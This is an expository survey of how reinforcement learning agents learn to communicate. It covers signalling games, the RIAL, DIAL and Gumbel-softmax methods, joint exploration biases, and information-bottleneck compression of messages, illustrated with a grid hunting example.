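# Symbolic and linguistic communication among reinforcement learning agents

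## How learning agents communicate and what counts as an abstraction

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program, or *agent*, observes its surroundings, acts on them, and receives a number, the *reward*, that measures how well it did. Training adjusts the agent's *policy*, the rule that turns observations into actions, so that actions that led to reward become more likely. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn in the same environment. Often each sees only part of it (*partial observability*), and a team may then do better if its members tell one another what they see or plan.

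Tan (1993) found in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that an extra sensation from another agent helps a learner that can use it efficiently. The experimenter chose whether Tan's agents shared sensations, whole episodes or learned policies. In much of the later work, agents learn what to communicate during training. In *emergent communication*, which *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes as the main trend in the field, messages start without meaning and acquire it through use.

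### A hunt on a grid

Hunting games on a grid are a common small test for such agents. In *Learning Emergent Discrete Message Communication for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2021), four predators chase four prey on a 7 × 7 board. The predators learn, while the prey follow fixed, partly random escape rules. Each predator can see up to two cells away, and in the runs with messages it sees prey but not other predators. A capture requires at least two predators next to the prey and earns 10 points. If a predator attempts a capture alone, the team loses half a point.

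A smaller version has two hunters and one prey. Each hunter knows its own position and sees everything up to two cells away in every direction. Counting from the south-west corner, hunter A is at column 5, row 5, hunter B is at column 6, row 2, and the prey is at column 7, row 6. A sees the prey, but B sees neither the prey nor A. If A attacks alone, the team loses points, so A needs to communicate with B.

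### The Dec-POMDP and its message channel

The standard model of such a team is the *decentralised partially observable Markov decision process*, or Dec-POMDP. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and the actions. The plain model contains no set of possible messages, as *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (2011) points out. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Communication-Based Decomposition Mechanisms for Decentralized MDPs*, add an alphabet of messages and a price for sending them. Their definition is for two agents. Extended to any number, and with the discount factor that learning methods use, it reads

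$$\langle I, S, \{A_i\}, \Sigma, C_\Sigma, P, R, \{\Omega_i\}, O, T, \gamma \rangle$$

- $I$ is the set of agents, here A and B.
- $S$ is the set of states. A state of the hunt says where A, B and the prey stand, which allows at most $49^3 = 117{,}649$ arrangements.
- $A_i$ is the set of physical actions open to agent $i$: the four moves, waiting and attacking.
- $\Sigma$ is the alphabet of messages, and $C_\Sigma$ gives the cost of sending each one. Silence costs nothing.
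- $P$ gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and everyone's actions. The prey's random flight enters here.
- $R$ is the reward, one number for the whole team.
- $\Omega_i$ is the set of observations agent $i$ can have, and $O$ gives their probabilities. In the hunt an observation is the agent's own position and the contents of the cells around it.
- $T$ is the horizon, the number of steps before the hunt ends.
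- $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less.

A solution is a *joint policy*, one policy for each agent, and the best joint policy earns the most reward on average. Goldman and Zilberstein split each agent's policy into a rule for acting and a rule for sending:

$$\delta_i^A : \Omega_i^* \times \Sigma^* \to A_i \qquad\qquad \delta_i^\Sigma : \Omega_i^* \times \Sigma^* \to \Sigma$$

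The star stands for a sequence of any length, so both rules can use everything the agent has seen and received so far. B needs this in the hunt because it must still act on A's message some steps after receiving it. Recent work often merges the two rules. In *Attention-based Hierarchical Variational Information Bottleneck for Robust Multi-Agent Communication under Variable Bandwidth* (2026), each action combines a physical act with a message that reaches the other agents one step later.

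The model assumes a shared reward, but some hunting experiments don't have one. *Learning when to Communicate at Scale in Multiagent Cooperative and Competitive Tasks* (2018) introduced a widely copied version of the hunting task with cooperative, mixed and competitive rewards. *When to Communicate* (2026) uses the mixed setting, in which each predator earns its own reward and has no explicit incentive to help the others. Results from this setting are evidence about when a self-interested agent will communicate, which is a different question from how teammates come to understand each other.

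Partial views make finding the best joint policy much harder. In the worst case, the time needed grows as a polynomial in the size of the problem if every agent sees the full state, but essentially as a double exponential in a Dec-POMDP (Amato, 2024, *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*). A free and perfect channel would remove much of the difficulty, because the agents could pool all they know and act as one controller. Real channels are limited or take resources to use, so the agents must choose what to send.

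### Training together, acting apart

Most cooperative methods train the agents with more information than they will have later. In *centralised training with decentralised execution*, training may use anything a simulator can supply, such as the full state or the other agents' policies. Afterwards, each agent acts only on its own history and any messages the task allows. Amato traces the idea to work on team decisions in the 1950s and notes that nobody has defined it formally.

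A common form uses a *centralised critic*, a network that estimates how much reward will follow from a given state and set of actions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the critic as $Q_i(s, a_1, \dots, a_N)$ and the agent's policy as $\pi_i(\cdot \mid o_i)$, where $s$ is the full state and $o_i$ is only what agent $i$ observes. In the hunt, the critic receives the whole board during training, so it can assign a high value to B's step north even though B could not see the prey. After training, B acts without the critic, using only its own window, its memory and whatever A sends.

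### One fact in five forms

A could send its information in any of the forms below. The symbol and the numbers in the vector are made up for illustration.

| Form | What A sends | What B needs in order to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Raw observation | A's position and the contents of all 25 cells in its view | The layout of the data |
| Real-valued vector | (0.81, −1.32, 0.07, 0.44) | A network whose training fitted it to A's vectors |
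| Symbol | Symbol 2, from a vocabulary of 4 | The same code as A |
| Sentence | "There is prey near the north-east corner." | The words and the grammar |
| Program | `if not next_to(prey): step_towards(7,6); elif partner_next_to(prey): attack; else: wait` | An interpreter, and a way to check each condition |

Agents learn differently when they communicate with symbols instead of vectors. Lazaridou and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, explain that a vector lets the training signal flow back from the receiver's network into the sender's, so the two agents are in effect one large network. A *discrete symbol*, an element of a finite vocabulary, blocks that flow. In the basic discrete setup, each agent learns from the task reward alone and treats the other as part of its environment. This makes training harder, but it is closer to human communication,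 since people cannot adjust one another's brains and human language is itself discrete.

In the 7 × 7 hunt, agents that sent vectors earned the highest returns. Agents that sent bits caught up as their vocabulary grew to $2^{32}$ possible messages, and agents using any of the discrete schemes did much better than agents that sent no messages. This is good evidence that discrete messages can be effective in that game, but weaker evidence for small codes that a person could read, since $2^{32}$ is over four billion.

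A sentence adds structure because its words can recur in other sentences with the same meaning, which makes the code *compositional*. If A sends a program instead, B can run it, and it covers cases that have not arisen yet, such as B reaching the prey before A does. Hand-designed agent languages supported this kind of message well before deep learning. *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication* (2011) describes a message type, "tell-how", that one agent uses to send another a plan.

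### Abstraction, grounding and neuro-symbolic methods

An *abstraction* is a mapping from many detailed situations to fewer categories that keeps the distinctions the task needs. In the hunt, for example, B can see columns 4 to 7 and rows 4 to 7 from column 6, row 6, which is the whole north-east corner of the board. Three matching cells do the same for the other corners, and the four views together cover all 49 cells. If the prey keeps still, four symbols are enough to bring B within sight of it wherever it is. The symbols can leave out the prey's exact cell because B can then see it directly.

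The same mapping may fail on a different task. If the prey runs, B may also need to know which way it is heading, which the four corner symbols omit. So one cannot tell from the code alone whether it is a good abstraction. A code can also be discrete without being an abstraction, as when a vocabulary has a separate symbol for each of the 49 cells and so merges none of them.

*Grounding* means tying a message to something outside the code, such as an observation (symbol 2 goes with prey in the north-east) or a human word. Grounded messages can be continuous vectors instead of symbols, as in *Learning to Ground Decentralized Multi-Agent Communication with Contrastive Learning* (2022). *Neuro-symbolic* methods combine neural networks with explicit structures such as programs, rules or logical predicates. A neuro-symbolic hunter might use a network to turn its view into the statement `prey_at(7,6)`,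 then apply a written rule to decide what follows from it.

### Measuring what a message carries

Information theory puts numbers on this. The *entropy* of an unknown quantity $X$ measures how uncertain one is about it, in bits:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A prey that is equally likely to be in any of 49 cells has $\log_2 49 \approx 5.6$ bits. The *mutual information* between $X$ and a message $M$ is the amount by which the message lowers that uncertainty on average:

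$$I(X;M) = H(X) - H(X \mid M)$$

Here $H(X \mid M)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the message is known. A message that names the prey's exact cell carries all 5.6 bits. A message in the corner code, which counts the middle column as west and the middle row as south, carries about 1.97 bits. The abstraction discards nearly two thirds of the information about the cell, but B still finds a prey that doesn't move.

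Lazaridou and Baroni describe tests for *positive signalling*, in which a sender's messages vary with what it observes or does, and for *positive listening*, in which a message changes the receiver's behaviour. A sender can pass the test for signalling even if the receiver ignores its messages.

### Lewis's signalling game

The philosopher David Lewis gave the simplest model of how signals come to mean anything. Suppose the prey is in the north or the south with equal probability. A sees where it is and sends one of two signals, $x$ or $y$. B sees only the signal and goes north or south. Both receive a reward of 1 if B goes the right way and 0 otherwise.

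| A's rule | B's rule | Average reward | Information about the prey |
|---|---|---|---|
| north → $x$, south → $y$ | $x$ → north, $y$ → south | 1 | 1 bit |
| north → $y$, south → $x$ | $y$ → north, $x$ → south | 1 | 1 bit |
| always $x$ | always north | ½ | 0 bits |

Before any signal, B's uncertainty is $-\tfrac12\log_2\tfrac12 - \tfrac12\log_2\tfrac12 = 1$ bit. Under either working code, the signal removes all of this uncertainty, so the mutual information is 1 bit. When A always sends $x$, B's uncertainty stays at 1 bit, so the mutual information is 0.

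All three rows are *equilibria*, meaning that neither agent can do better by changing its own rule while the other keeps to its own. This includes the useless row, because A gains nothing by signalling honestly if B always goes north, and B gains nothing by paying attention if A always sends $x$.

Whether learners escape the useless equilibrium depends on how many states there are and how likely each one is. Skyrms (2008), in *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers*, studies populations in which successful rules spread, a process that also describes a limiting case of reinforcement learning. With two equally likely states, almost every starting point leads to a working code. With unequal odds, some populations get stuck, because ignoring the signals can already work well. If the prey is in the north nine times in ten, B can succeed 90% of the time by ignoring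 A and always choosing north. With three equally likely states, learners can also get stuck in a code that doesn't distinguish between two of them. If sending one of the two signals lowers the payoff by more than 1, the loss outweighs the benefit of signalling and the working codes stop being equilibria.

Nothing about $x$ makes it the right signal for "north". The two working codes are equally good, and which one a pair learns depends on how its learning happened to go. In this sense, a signal's meaning is a convention, like driving on the right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) stresses that conventions can arise without explicit agreement, which matters here because the agents would need a language to negotiate one. The number of equally good codes grows quickly with the number of symbols, and the four corner symbols of the hunt allow $4! = 24$.

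When an A that learned the first code is paired with a B that learned the second, B goes the wrong way every time. The pair earns 0, less than it would by ignoring the channel, even though A's signal still carries a full bit of information about the prey. Mutual information measures how much a listener who knew the code could recover, so it can be high even when no listener on the team knows the code.

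### From language games to deep networks

Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) described "language games", small exchanges, such as a builder calling for a slab, in which a word gets its meaning from how people use it. Lewis turned a similar idea into a formal game in 1969. According to *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, he assumed rational players with common knowledge of their situation, and Skyrms later replaced rational choice with evolution and simple learning.

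Computer simulations followed. In a 1998 simulation by Batali, described by Lazaridou and Baroni, one network turned the meaning of a simple phrase into a string of characters, and another recovered the meaning from the string. The strings came to mirror the grammar of the phrases. In *A Survey on Emergent Language*, Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2024) observe that most early simulations were hand-crafted and used supervised learning, in which the program trains on correct answers, rather than agents acting in a world. Deep reinforcement learning made a wider range of simulations possible. By 2017, a pair of networks could learn to pick out one of two photographs, drawn from about 500 categories, using a single symbol and training only on whether they succeeded.

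*The Five Ws of Multi-Agent Communication* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the years since as a series of attempts to fix problems with earlier methods. Messages that agents learned from reward worked but were opaque and tied to one task, so researchers turned to discrete, language-like codes. Those proved hard to ground and to scale, so interest moved to large language models, which have already learned human language. This tidy account is better at showing where attention went than which approach is best, since work on all of them continues.

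Researchers hold four main views on where agents' messages should come from. Some train agents on reward alone, hoping for codes that fit the task closely without a designer having to guess what is worth saying. Others think training should also compress messages into a small set of discrete symbols, for instance with an *information bottleneck*, which penalises a message for detail the task does not need. They hope for messages that take few bits to send and amount to real abstractions. Supporters of programs and logic want messages that an agent can execute and a person can check line by line. The fourth view starts from human language, so that people can follow and join the exchange, and so that agents who have never met share a vocabulary from the first message.

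## Letting reward alone shape the code

The case for training on reward alone is that designers rarely know in advance what a team of agents will need to tell one another. The corner code from the hunt may fail if the prey runs, and may waste symbols if a third hunter joins. Training can adapt the code to such changes even if no one foresaw them.

Such training can produce conventions a designer might miss. In *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations* (2018), Mordatch and Abbeel found that agents directing a partner to a landmark learned to name the action before the destination. A partner that receives the symbol for "go" can start moving towards the middle of the landmarks while it waits for the rest of the message. They also argue that programs trained to imitate human text do not learn why language exists, and that task success can be scored precisely without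 human judges.

The drawback is that agents must search a very large number of possible policies. In *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016) tested agents on a riddle about prisoners. Each day a warden takes one prisoner, picked at random, to a room with a light switch, the prisoners' only way to leave a message. The prisoner in the room may announce that everyone has visited it. The team earns 1 if that is true and loses 1 if it is false. With four prisoners and ten days, a single agent already has $4^{88{,}572}$ possible policies.

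### Messages as actions

*Reinforced inter-agent learning* (RIAL), the simpler of the two methods Foerster and colleagues proposed, treats sending a message like any other action. Each agent's network estimates a *Q-value* for every physical action and every message. This is the total reward the agent can expect if it picks that option now and chooses well afterwards. The agent takes the action and the message with the highest Q-values, except that 5% of the time it picks at random to explore. Because actions and messages are valued separately, a hunter with six actions and four symbols needs 10 network outputs instead of the 24 needed to value every combination.

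Training shrinks the gap between the value of the message the agent sent and a target based on what happened next:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[(y_t - Q_m(o_t, m'_{t-1}, h_{t-1}, m_t; \theta))^2\big], \qquad y_t = r_t + \gamma \max_{m} Q_m(o_{t+1}, m'_t, h_t, m; \theta^-)$$

Here $o_t$ is the agent's observation, $m'_{t-1}$ is the message from its partner, $h_{t-1}$ is its memory, and $m_t$ is the message it sent. The network's weights are $\theta$, and $\theta^-$ is an older copy of them that keeps the target steady. Q-learning normally also trains on stored experience, but Foerster and colleagues disabled this because the other agents keep changing, which makes old episodes misleading.

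Suppose agent A sends symbol 2 whenever the prey is in the north-east. Agent B doesn't know the code yet and wanders south, so the team catches nothing and the value of sending symbol 2 falls, although there was nothing wrong with it. The team earns a reward only when B's interpretation of a symbol already matches A's use of it, and random exploration seldom produces that match.

In one small game the sender's learning signal vanishes on average. Agent 1 sees a random bit $s_1$. Agent 2 sees another, $s_2$, and chooses an action $a_2$, also a bit. Both receive

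$$r = (-1)^{s_1+s_2+a_2}$$

which is 1 when the three bits add up to an even number and −1 otherwise. If agent 2 knew $s_1$, it could win every time. Until the two have a code, wins and losses are equally likely whatever agent 1 sends, so every message has an average reward of 0 and no message looks better than another.

### Passing gradients through the channel

*Differentiable inter-agent learning* (DIAL), the other method, gives the sender more to go on. During training, A's message is a real number $m$, so B's error can flow back into A's weights:

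$$\frac{\partial (\Delta Q_B)^2}{\partial \theta_A} = \frac{\partial (\Delta Q_B)^2}{\partial \hat m}\cdot\frac{\partial \hat m}{\partial m}\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial \theta_A}$$

$\Delta Q_B$ is the gap between B's target and B's estimate, and $\hat m$ is the message as B receives it. With RIAL, A learns only how well the episode went. With DIAL, A also learns which direction of change in its message would have reduced B's error. In the game with three bits, this signal depends on what agent 2 saw and did, so wins and losses no longer cancel out.

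The task still allows only discrete messages once training is over. DIAL therefore passes each message through a unit that behaves differently in the two phases:

$$\hat m = \begin{cases} \text{Logistic}(\mathcal{N}(m,\sigma)) & \text{during training} \\ 1 \text{ if } m>0, \text{ otherwise } 0 & \text{afterwards} \end{cases}$$

In training, the unit adds random noise of size $\sigma$ and squashes the result to between 0 and 1. The noise may change the sign of a message near zero, so A learns to send numbers far from zero, and rounding them later loses little information. Foerster and colleagues found the noise essential.

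With three prisoners, both methods learned an optimal policy within 5,000 episodes. In DIAL's code, the light shows whether one or two prisoners have visited before. With four prisoners, DIAL did best when all the agents shared one set of weights, while RIAL agents with separate weights did no better than agents that could not communicate. In another game, two agents each saw a handwritten digit and could send one bit per step for four steps before guessing the other's digit. DIAL found a binary code for the ten digits, but RIAL failed to learn. According to *A Survey of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Communication* (2022), the experiments with RIAL, DIAL and a contemporary method called CommNet all used fully cooperative tasks with few agents.

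### Sampling symbols

Many later systems drop Q-values and train the message policy directly. The policy $\phi_\theta(m \mid x)$ gives the probability of each symbol $m$ after the history $x$ of everything the agent has seen, done and received. The agent draws a symbol at random from these probabilities, and training follows the *policy gradient*

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[\hat A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \phi_\theta(m_t \mid x_t)\big]$$

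The *advantage* $\hat A_t$ measures how much better things went than the agent expected. If they went better, the symbol becomes more likely in that situation, and if they went worse, less likely. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used version, limits how far one batch of experience can change the policy:

$$J_m = \mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\big], \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\phi_\theta(m_t \mid x_t)}{\phi_{\text{old}}(m_t \mid x_t)}$$

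Like RIAL, this needs no access to the partner's network, and it shares RIAL's weakness, since the sender learns from a single number.

The *Gumbel-softmax* relaxation brings DIAL's advantage to vocabularies of any size. A choice among $K$ symbols has no gradient, because a small change in the weights either leaves the chosen symbol as it was or swaps it for another. The relaxation replaces the choice with a blend that changes smoothly:

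$$G_k = \frac{\exp((\log p_k + g_k)/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp((\log p_j + g_j)/\tau)}, \qquad g_k = -\log(-\log u_k)$$

Each $u_k$ is a fresh random number between 0 and 1. Picking the symbol with the largest $\log p_k + g_k$ would give an exact random draw from the probabilities $p$. The formula instead produces a blend of the symbols, which gets closer to a single symbol as the temperature $\tau$ falls. Suppose two symbols have probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, and their noise values $g_k$ are 0.2 and 1.5. The second symbol then has the larger sum. At $\tau = 1$ the blend is (0.39, 0.61), and at $\tau = 0.1$ it is (0.01, 0.99), which is nearly a discrete symbol.

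### Words in a simulated world

Mordatch and Abbeel used this relaxation in one of the best-known early demonstrations. Their agents move about a flat simulated world with coloured landmarks. Each has a private goal made up of an action (go somewhere, look at something or do nothing), a place and the agent that should do it, which may be someone else. Each agent's frame of reference is randomly rotated, so words like "top" or "left" would be useless for communication. At each step an agent may utter one of 20 symbols, for a small penalty.

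The agents also earned a reward for reusing popular symbols:

$$r_c = \sum \log \frac{n_k}{\alpha + n - 1}$$

Here $n_k$ counts how often the agents have used symbol $k$, $n$ is the total for all symbols, and $\alpha$ is a constant. The sum runs over every symbol uttered. A symbol that makes up half of all use carries a penalty of about 0.7, and one that makes up 1% carries a penalty of about 4.6, so agents stop using rare synonyms. Allowing fewer symbols worked badly because agents got stuck in codes that merged different concepts.

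The agents developed separate symbols for landmark colours and types of action and, in worlds with three agents, for each agent. When there was only one landmark, they developed no word for it because the context made it clear. The average reward rose from −0.920 without communication to −0.392 with discrete symbols, slightly below the −0.332 reached with the blended symbols used in training. When the experimenters removed the symbols but let the agents see one another, the agents indicated a landmark by gazing at it or leading the way to it.

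Task reward alone probably does not explain all of this. The simulator was differentiable, so gradients flowed through the physics as well as the messages, and the agents earned a further reward for predicting one another's goals. Mordatch and Abbeel attribute the compositional code partly to the vocabulary pressure and partly to training on many different worlds at once.

### Foraging with separate learners

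Piriyajitakonkij, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *From Grunts to Grammar*, removed most of that help. Each agent trains its own weights independently with PPO, and no gradients pass between agents through the communication channel. The only addition to the task reward is a small bonus for varied actions and messages. Two agents share a 5 × 5 grid, see a 3 × 3 window, cannot see each other, and send one of four symbols at every step. In the *score game* there are two items, and each agent sees the score of only one. Both agents must pick up the higher-scoring item at the same moment. Success gives a reward of 1 plus a bonus for speed, and failure gives −1. In the *order game* two items appear at different times, and the agents must collect them in the order they appeared. In this game the agents can exchange messages only from adjacent cells, so they have to communicate about what they saw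 earlier.

Pairs succeeded in more than 95% of episodes, but the code they learned was odd. In the score game, Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues also paired agents with exact copies of themselves:

| Agents in training | Similarity of their messages | Success with each other | Success with a copy of itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, paired only with each other | 0.215 | 98.7% | 6.5% |
| Two, also paired with copies of themselves | 0.598 | 96.8% | 96.8% |
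| Three, paired only with one another | 0.527 | 97.7% | 94.4% |

An agent in the top row understands its partner's messages but not its own. In Lewis's game, this would mean that A says $x$ for north but reads $y$ as north, because that is what B says. The reward never penalises this mismatch, so the pair has two one-way codes. Adding a third agent, C, prevents this. C isn't told which partner it has, so it must read A's and B's messages in the same way, and A and B end up speaking alike.

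Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues claim that these codes have five properties of human language. *Interchangeability* is an agent's ability to understand its own messages, which they measure by dividing its success with copies of itself by its success with other agents. *Arbitrariness* means that signals are conventional, and it shows when two agents use different codes and still cooperate. *Cultural transmission* appears in a ring of 15 agents, where each trains only with its neighbours and with copies of itself. Agents' messages become gradually less similar the farther apart they are on the ring.

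A simple classifier can recover the items' positions and times of appearance from the messages at better than chance, which is the evidence for *displacement*, or talking about things that are out of sight. Results from the score game fit with this. When both scores were high, so that neither agent could guess the answer from its own item, agents with messages succeeded 85% of the time. Without messages, they succeeded 60% of the time if they could see each other and 40% if they could not.

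The claim of *compositionality* is the weakest. It was measured by *topographic similarity*, the rank correlation between how different two situations are and how different their messages are. Three agents with four symbols scored about 0.31, where 1 is the maximum. A code with no reusable parts could also get a high value if its strings changed gradually with an item's score. The results come from three training runs per setting. Success in the score game fell from 96% on the 5 × 5 training grid to 33% on a 9 × 9 grid.

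### The joint exploration problem

Foraging pairs did learn to talk, but in other tasks independent learners never leave the useless equilibrium of Lewis's game, in which neither agent gains by being the first to use the channel. This deadlock often persists even when the messages have a slight regularity that the listener could learn from. In *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019) explain that when the task has a single best policy without communication, the right response to a nearly random message is to ignore it.

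The uneven version of Lewis's game shows how strong this effect can be. The prey is in the north nine times in ten, and A sends the correct signal with probability $q$. When B receives the signal for south, it should still go north as long as

$$0.9\,(1-q) > 0.1\,q$$

which holds whenever $q$ is below 0.9. A has to become 90% reliable before B gains anything by listening, and during all that time A earns nothing for improving. Bonuses for random exploration, which reinforcement learning often needs, make matters worse by pushing A's messages back towards chance.

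Eccles and colleagues add a term to each agent's training objective so that one side starts using the channel before the other does. The speaker's term encourages positive signalling:

$$L_{ps} = -\lambda H(\bar\phi) + \big(H(m \mid x) - H_{\text{target}}\big)^2$$

$H(\bar\phi)$ is the entropy of the average message distribution across all situations. It should be high, so that the speaker uses its whole vocabulary. $H(m \mid x)$ is the entropy within one situation, which should be low but not zero. Simply maximising the mutual information between messages and history gave poor results, perhaps because the gradient becomes infinite as the speaker becomes fully consistent. Setting a target for $H(m \mid x)$ of about half the maximum entropy avoids that.

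The listener's term encourages positive listening:

$$L_{pl} = -\sum_a \big|\pi(a \mid x) - \bar\pi(a \mid x')\big|$$

Here $x'$ is the listener's history with the messages left out, and $\bar\pi$ is a prediction of what the listener would do without them. Neither term determines what a message should mean, and most policies that satisfy them are useless for the task. The terms are meant only to get the agents using the channel, so that reward can shape how they use it.

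They tried this on two games. In the first, the speaker sees a handwritten digit and sends one of 20 symbols. The listener sees another digit and must name the sum. In the second, *Treasure Hunt*, one agent can find treasure at the bottom of one of four tunnels but cannot reach it, while its partner can reach it but has to search inefficiently to find it. They counted a run as good if its final reward beat what agents could earn without communicating. Each figure covers 50 runs.

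| Added terms | Good runs, sum of digits | Good runs, Treasure Hunt | Average reward, Treasure Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 28% | 12.45 |
| Speaker's | 98% | 84% | 14.22 |
| Listener's | 88% | 64% | 13.94 |
| Both | 100% | 94% | 15.14 |

The order of events in the digit game supports the explanation. With the listener's term alone, the reward the speaker could gain by communicating rose first, and the listener's possible gain followed. With the speaker's term alone, the order was reversed. Rewarding the speaker for influencing the listener, an earlier proposal, produced no good runs in this game, perhaps because a speaker can influence a listener with messages unrelated to what the speaker sees.

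The terms are more reliable at getting agents to communicate than at making them communicate well. In a typical Treasure Hunt run with both terms, the finder reported only whether the treasure was in the rightmost tunnel, so if it wasn't, its partner had to search the other three. Eccles and colleagues acknowledge that the terms only partly solve the joint exploration problem.

### Messages that carry a rule

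The same deadlock appeared in a harder setting in *Learning a non-linguistic code for inferred rules from reward* (Capone, September 2026). A speaker network sees a few worked examples of a rule that transforms coloured grids, such as "rotate, then recolour". The speaker sends eight symbols from a vocabulary of 32 to an *executor*, which has not seen the examples and must apply the rule to a new grid. The test uses 100 three-step rules that never occur in training, even in rotated or recoloured form, and a grid counts as correct only if every cell is right.

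With a speaker trained on reward, the executor scored 15.8% on the new rules. It scored 19.1% when gradients passed through the channel using a version of Gumbel-softmax, and 19.2% when the messages were real-valued vectors. Scrambling the messages almost entirely destroyed performance, and a new executor could learn the reward-trained code and solve 11 to 12%. This is fairly good evidence that reward can produce a code for procedures, which is harder than producing one for labelling objects.

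The 15.8% success rate depended on a good deal of help beyond reward. Capone trained the speaker's vision separately; when it was learned through the channel instead, success was 1.7%. The executor learned from the correct answers, so only the speaker depended on reward. The code worked when training moved from single operations to pairs and then triples. When all of them came at once, the speaker drifted towards sending the same message whatever it saw, and success fell to 2.3%. Adding a speaker's term like that of Eccles and colleagues raised success back to 15.0% without staged training. A second set of operations never showed this collapse. Capone tried four ways to predict which sets were at risk, and none worked.

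Even without a collapse, reward produced a coarser code than gradients did. Speakers learned to name 239 families of rules taken from a public set of grid puzzles. The reward-trained speaker used about 50 messages for all of them, and its messages identified the right family 9% of the time, against 42% for the gradient-trained code. Longer messages and a larger vocabulary did not help. On the three-step rules, success was closely correlated with how well a message identified its rule, so merging rules seems to have removed distinctions that the executor needed. The groups of rules that shared a message also bear little relation to how people describe the same rules in English, so they would not be much use to a person reading the code.

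## Compressing messages into a small set of symbols

Capone's reward-trained speakers merged rules that the executor needed to tell apart. Researchers who favour compression accept merging in itself. They think abstraction comes from limited capacity, because a sender that doesn't have the capacity for a separate message for every situation has to treat some situations alike. The difficulty is getting the sender to merge the right ones. To do this, they penalise every bit a message carries and weigh that penalty against the value of keeping the information that matters.

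### The information bottleneck

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek gave the idea its standard form, the *information bottleneck*, in 1999. Let $X$ be what the sender sees, $M$ the message, and $Y$ the thing worth knowing. The best code minimises

$$I(X;M) - \beta\, I(M;Y)$$

The first term measures how many bits the message carries about its source, and the second measures how many it carries about $Y$. The constant $\beta$ sets how many extra bits about the source are acceptable in exchange for one more bit about $Y$.

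Suppose the prey is equally likely to be in any of the four corners of the board. A wall with a single gap now separates east from west, and agent B stands on the eastern side. If the prey is in the north-east or south-east corner, B should go to that corner. If it is in either western corner, B should go to the gap, where it can see both. B earns 1 for the right choice and 0 otherwise.

A code with one symbol per corner carries $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. Merging the two western corners gives symbols with probabilities ½, ¼ and ¼, which carry

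$$\tfrac12 \cdot 1 + \tfrac14 \cdot 2 + \tfrac14 \cdot 2 = 1.5 \text{ bits}$$

B does the same thing in both western cases, so the team loses no reward.

| Code | Bits | Average reward | Reward minus 0.1 per bit | Reward minus 0.4 per bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One symbol per corner | 2 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Western corners merged | 1.5 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| "South-east" or "elsewhere" | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.43 |
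| Silence | 0 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With a penalty of 0.1 per bit, the merged code is best. At 0.4, the agents do better without communicating, with B always going to the gap. The penalty must therefore be high enough to remove useless detail from the code but low enough that communicating is still worthwhile.

The merged code also suits only one task. If someone removes the wall, B needs to know which western corner to head for, and A has no symbol for that. To guard against codes this narrow, Tucker, Levy and colleagues, in *Trading off Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity in Emergent Communication* (2022), train agents to maximise a sum of three terms:

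$$\lambda_U\, \mathbb{E}[U(x,a)] \;-\; \lambda_I\, \mathbb{E}\big[D_{KL}(b_x \,\|\, \hat b_m)\big] \;-\; \lambda_C\, I(X;M)$$

The first term is *utility*, the reward $U$ when the sender sees $x$ and the listener does $a$. The second stands for *informativeness* and uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$ to measure the gap between the sender's belief about the world, $b_x$, and the belief a listener could form from the message, $\hat b_m$. The third is *complexity*, measured in bits. The last two terms are the information bottleneck again, because the average divergence equals $I(X;Y) - I(M;Y)$ and the code can't change $I(X;Y)$.

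In the example, half of the time the merged code leaves one bit of uncertainty about the corner, so the average divergence is 0.5 bits. A fourth symbol would remove this uncertainty but add 0.5 bits of complexity. The agents should therefore keep the fourth symbol whenever $\lambda_I$ is larger than $\lambda_C$, even though it doesn't increase their reward while the wall is in place.

The original bottleneck does not fit teams of agents perfectly. In *Intent-Grounded Compositional Communication through Mutual Information in Multi-Agent Teams*, Karten and Sycara (2022) point out that the information agents send and receive has a different dependency structure from the one the bottleneck assumes. They add that agents often need messages to coordinate, as well as messages about what the sender sees.

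### Describing what the sender sees

The simplest way to get informative symbols is to train the speaker without reward. *Learning to Ground Multi-Agent Communication with Autoencoders* (Lin, Huh and colleagues, 2021) describes aeComm, a method in which each agent learns to speak by compressing its own observations and learns to listen through reinforcement learning. The method limits the channel and trains messages to be informative, but it doesn't penalize each bit sent.

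An image encoder $\phi$ first turns the agent's view $o$ into 128 numbers. A second network squeezes these into a short message and rounds it to discrete values. A decoder then tries to recover the 128 numbers from the message, and training reduces the error

$$L = \big\|\phi(o) - \hat\phi(o)\big\|^2$$

Like a choice among symbols, rounding has no useful gradient. The *straight-through estimator* gets round this by rounding on the way forward and ignoring the rounding on the way back:

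$$m = \text{round}(z), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z} := \frac{\partial L}{\partial m}$$

If $z$ is 0.8, the message is 1. If the decoder would do better with a lower value, training pushes $z$ down, and once it falls below 0.5 the message becomes 0. DIAL also sends gradients through messages, but from one agent to another. In aeComm the decoder belongs to the speaker, so every agent trains separately.

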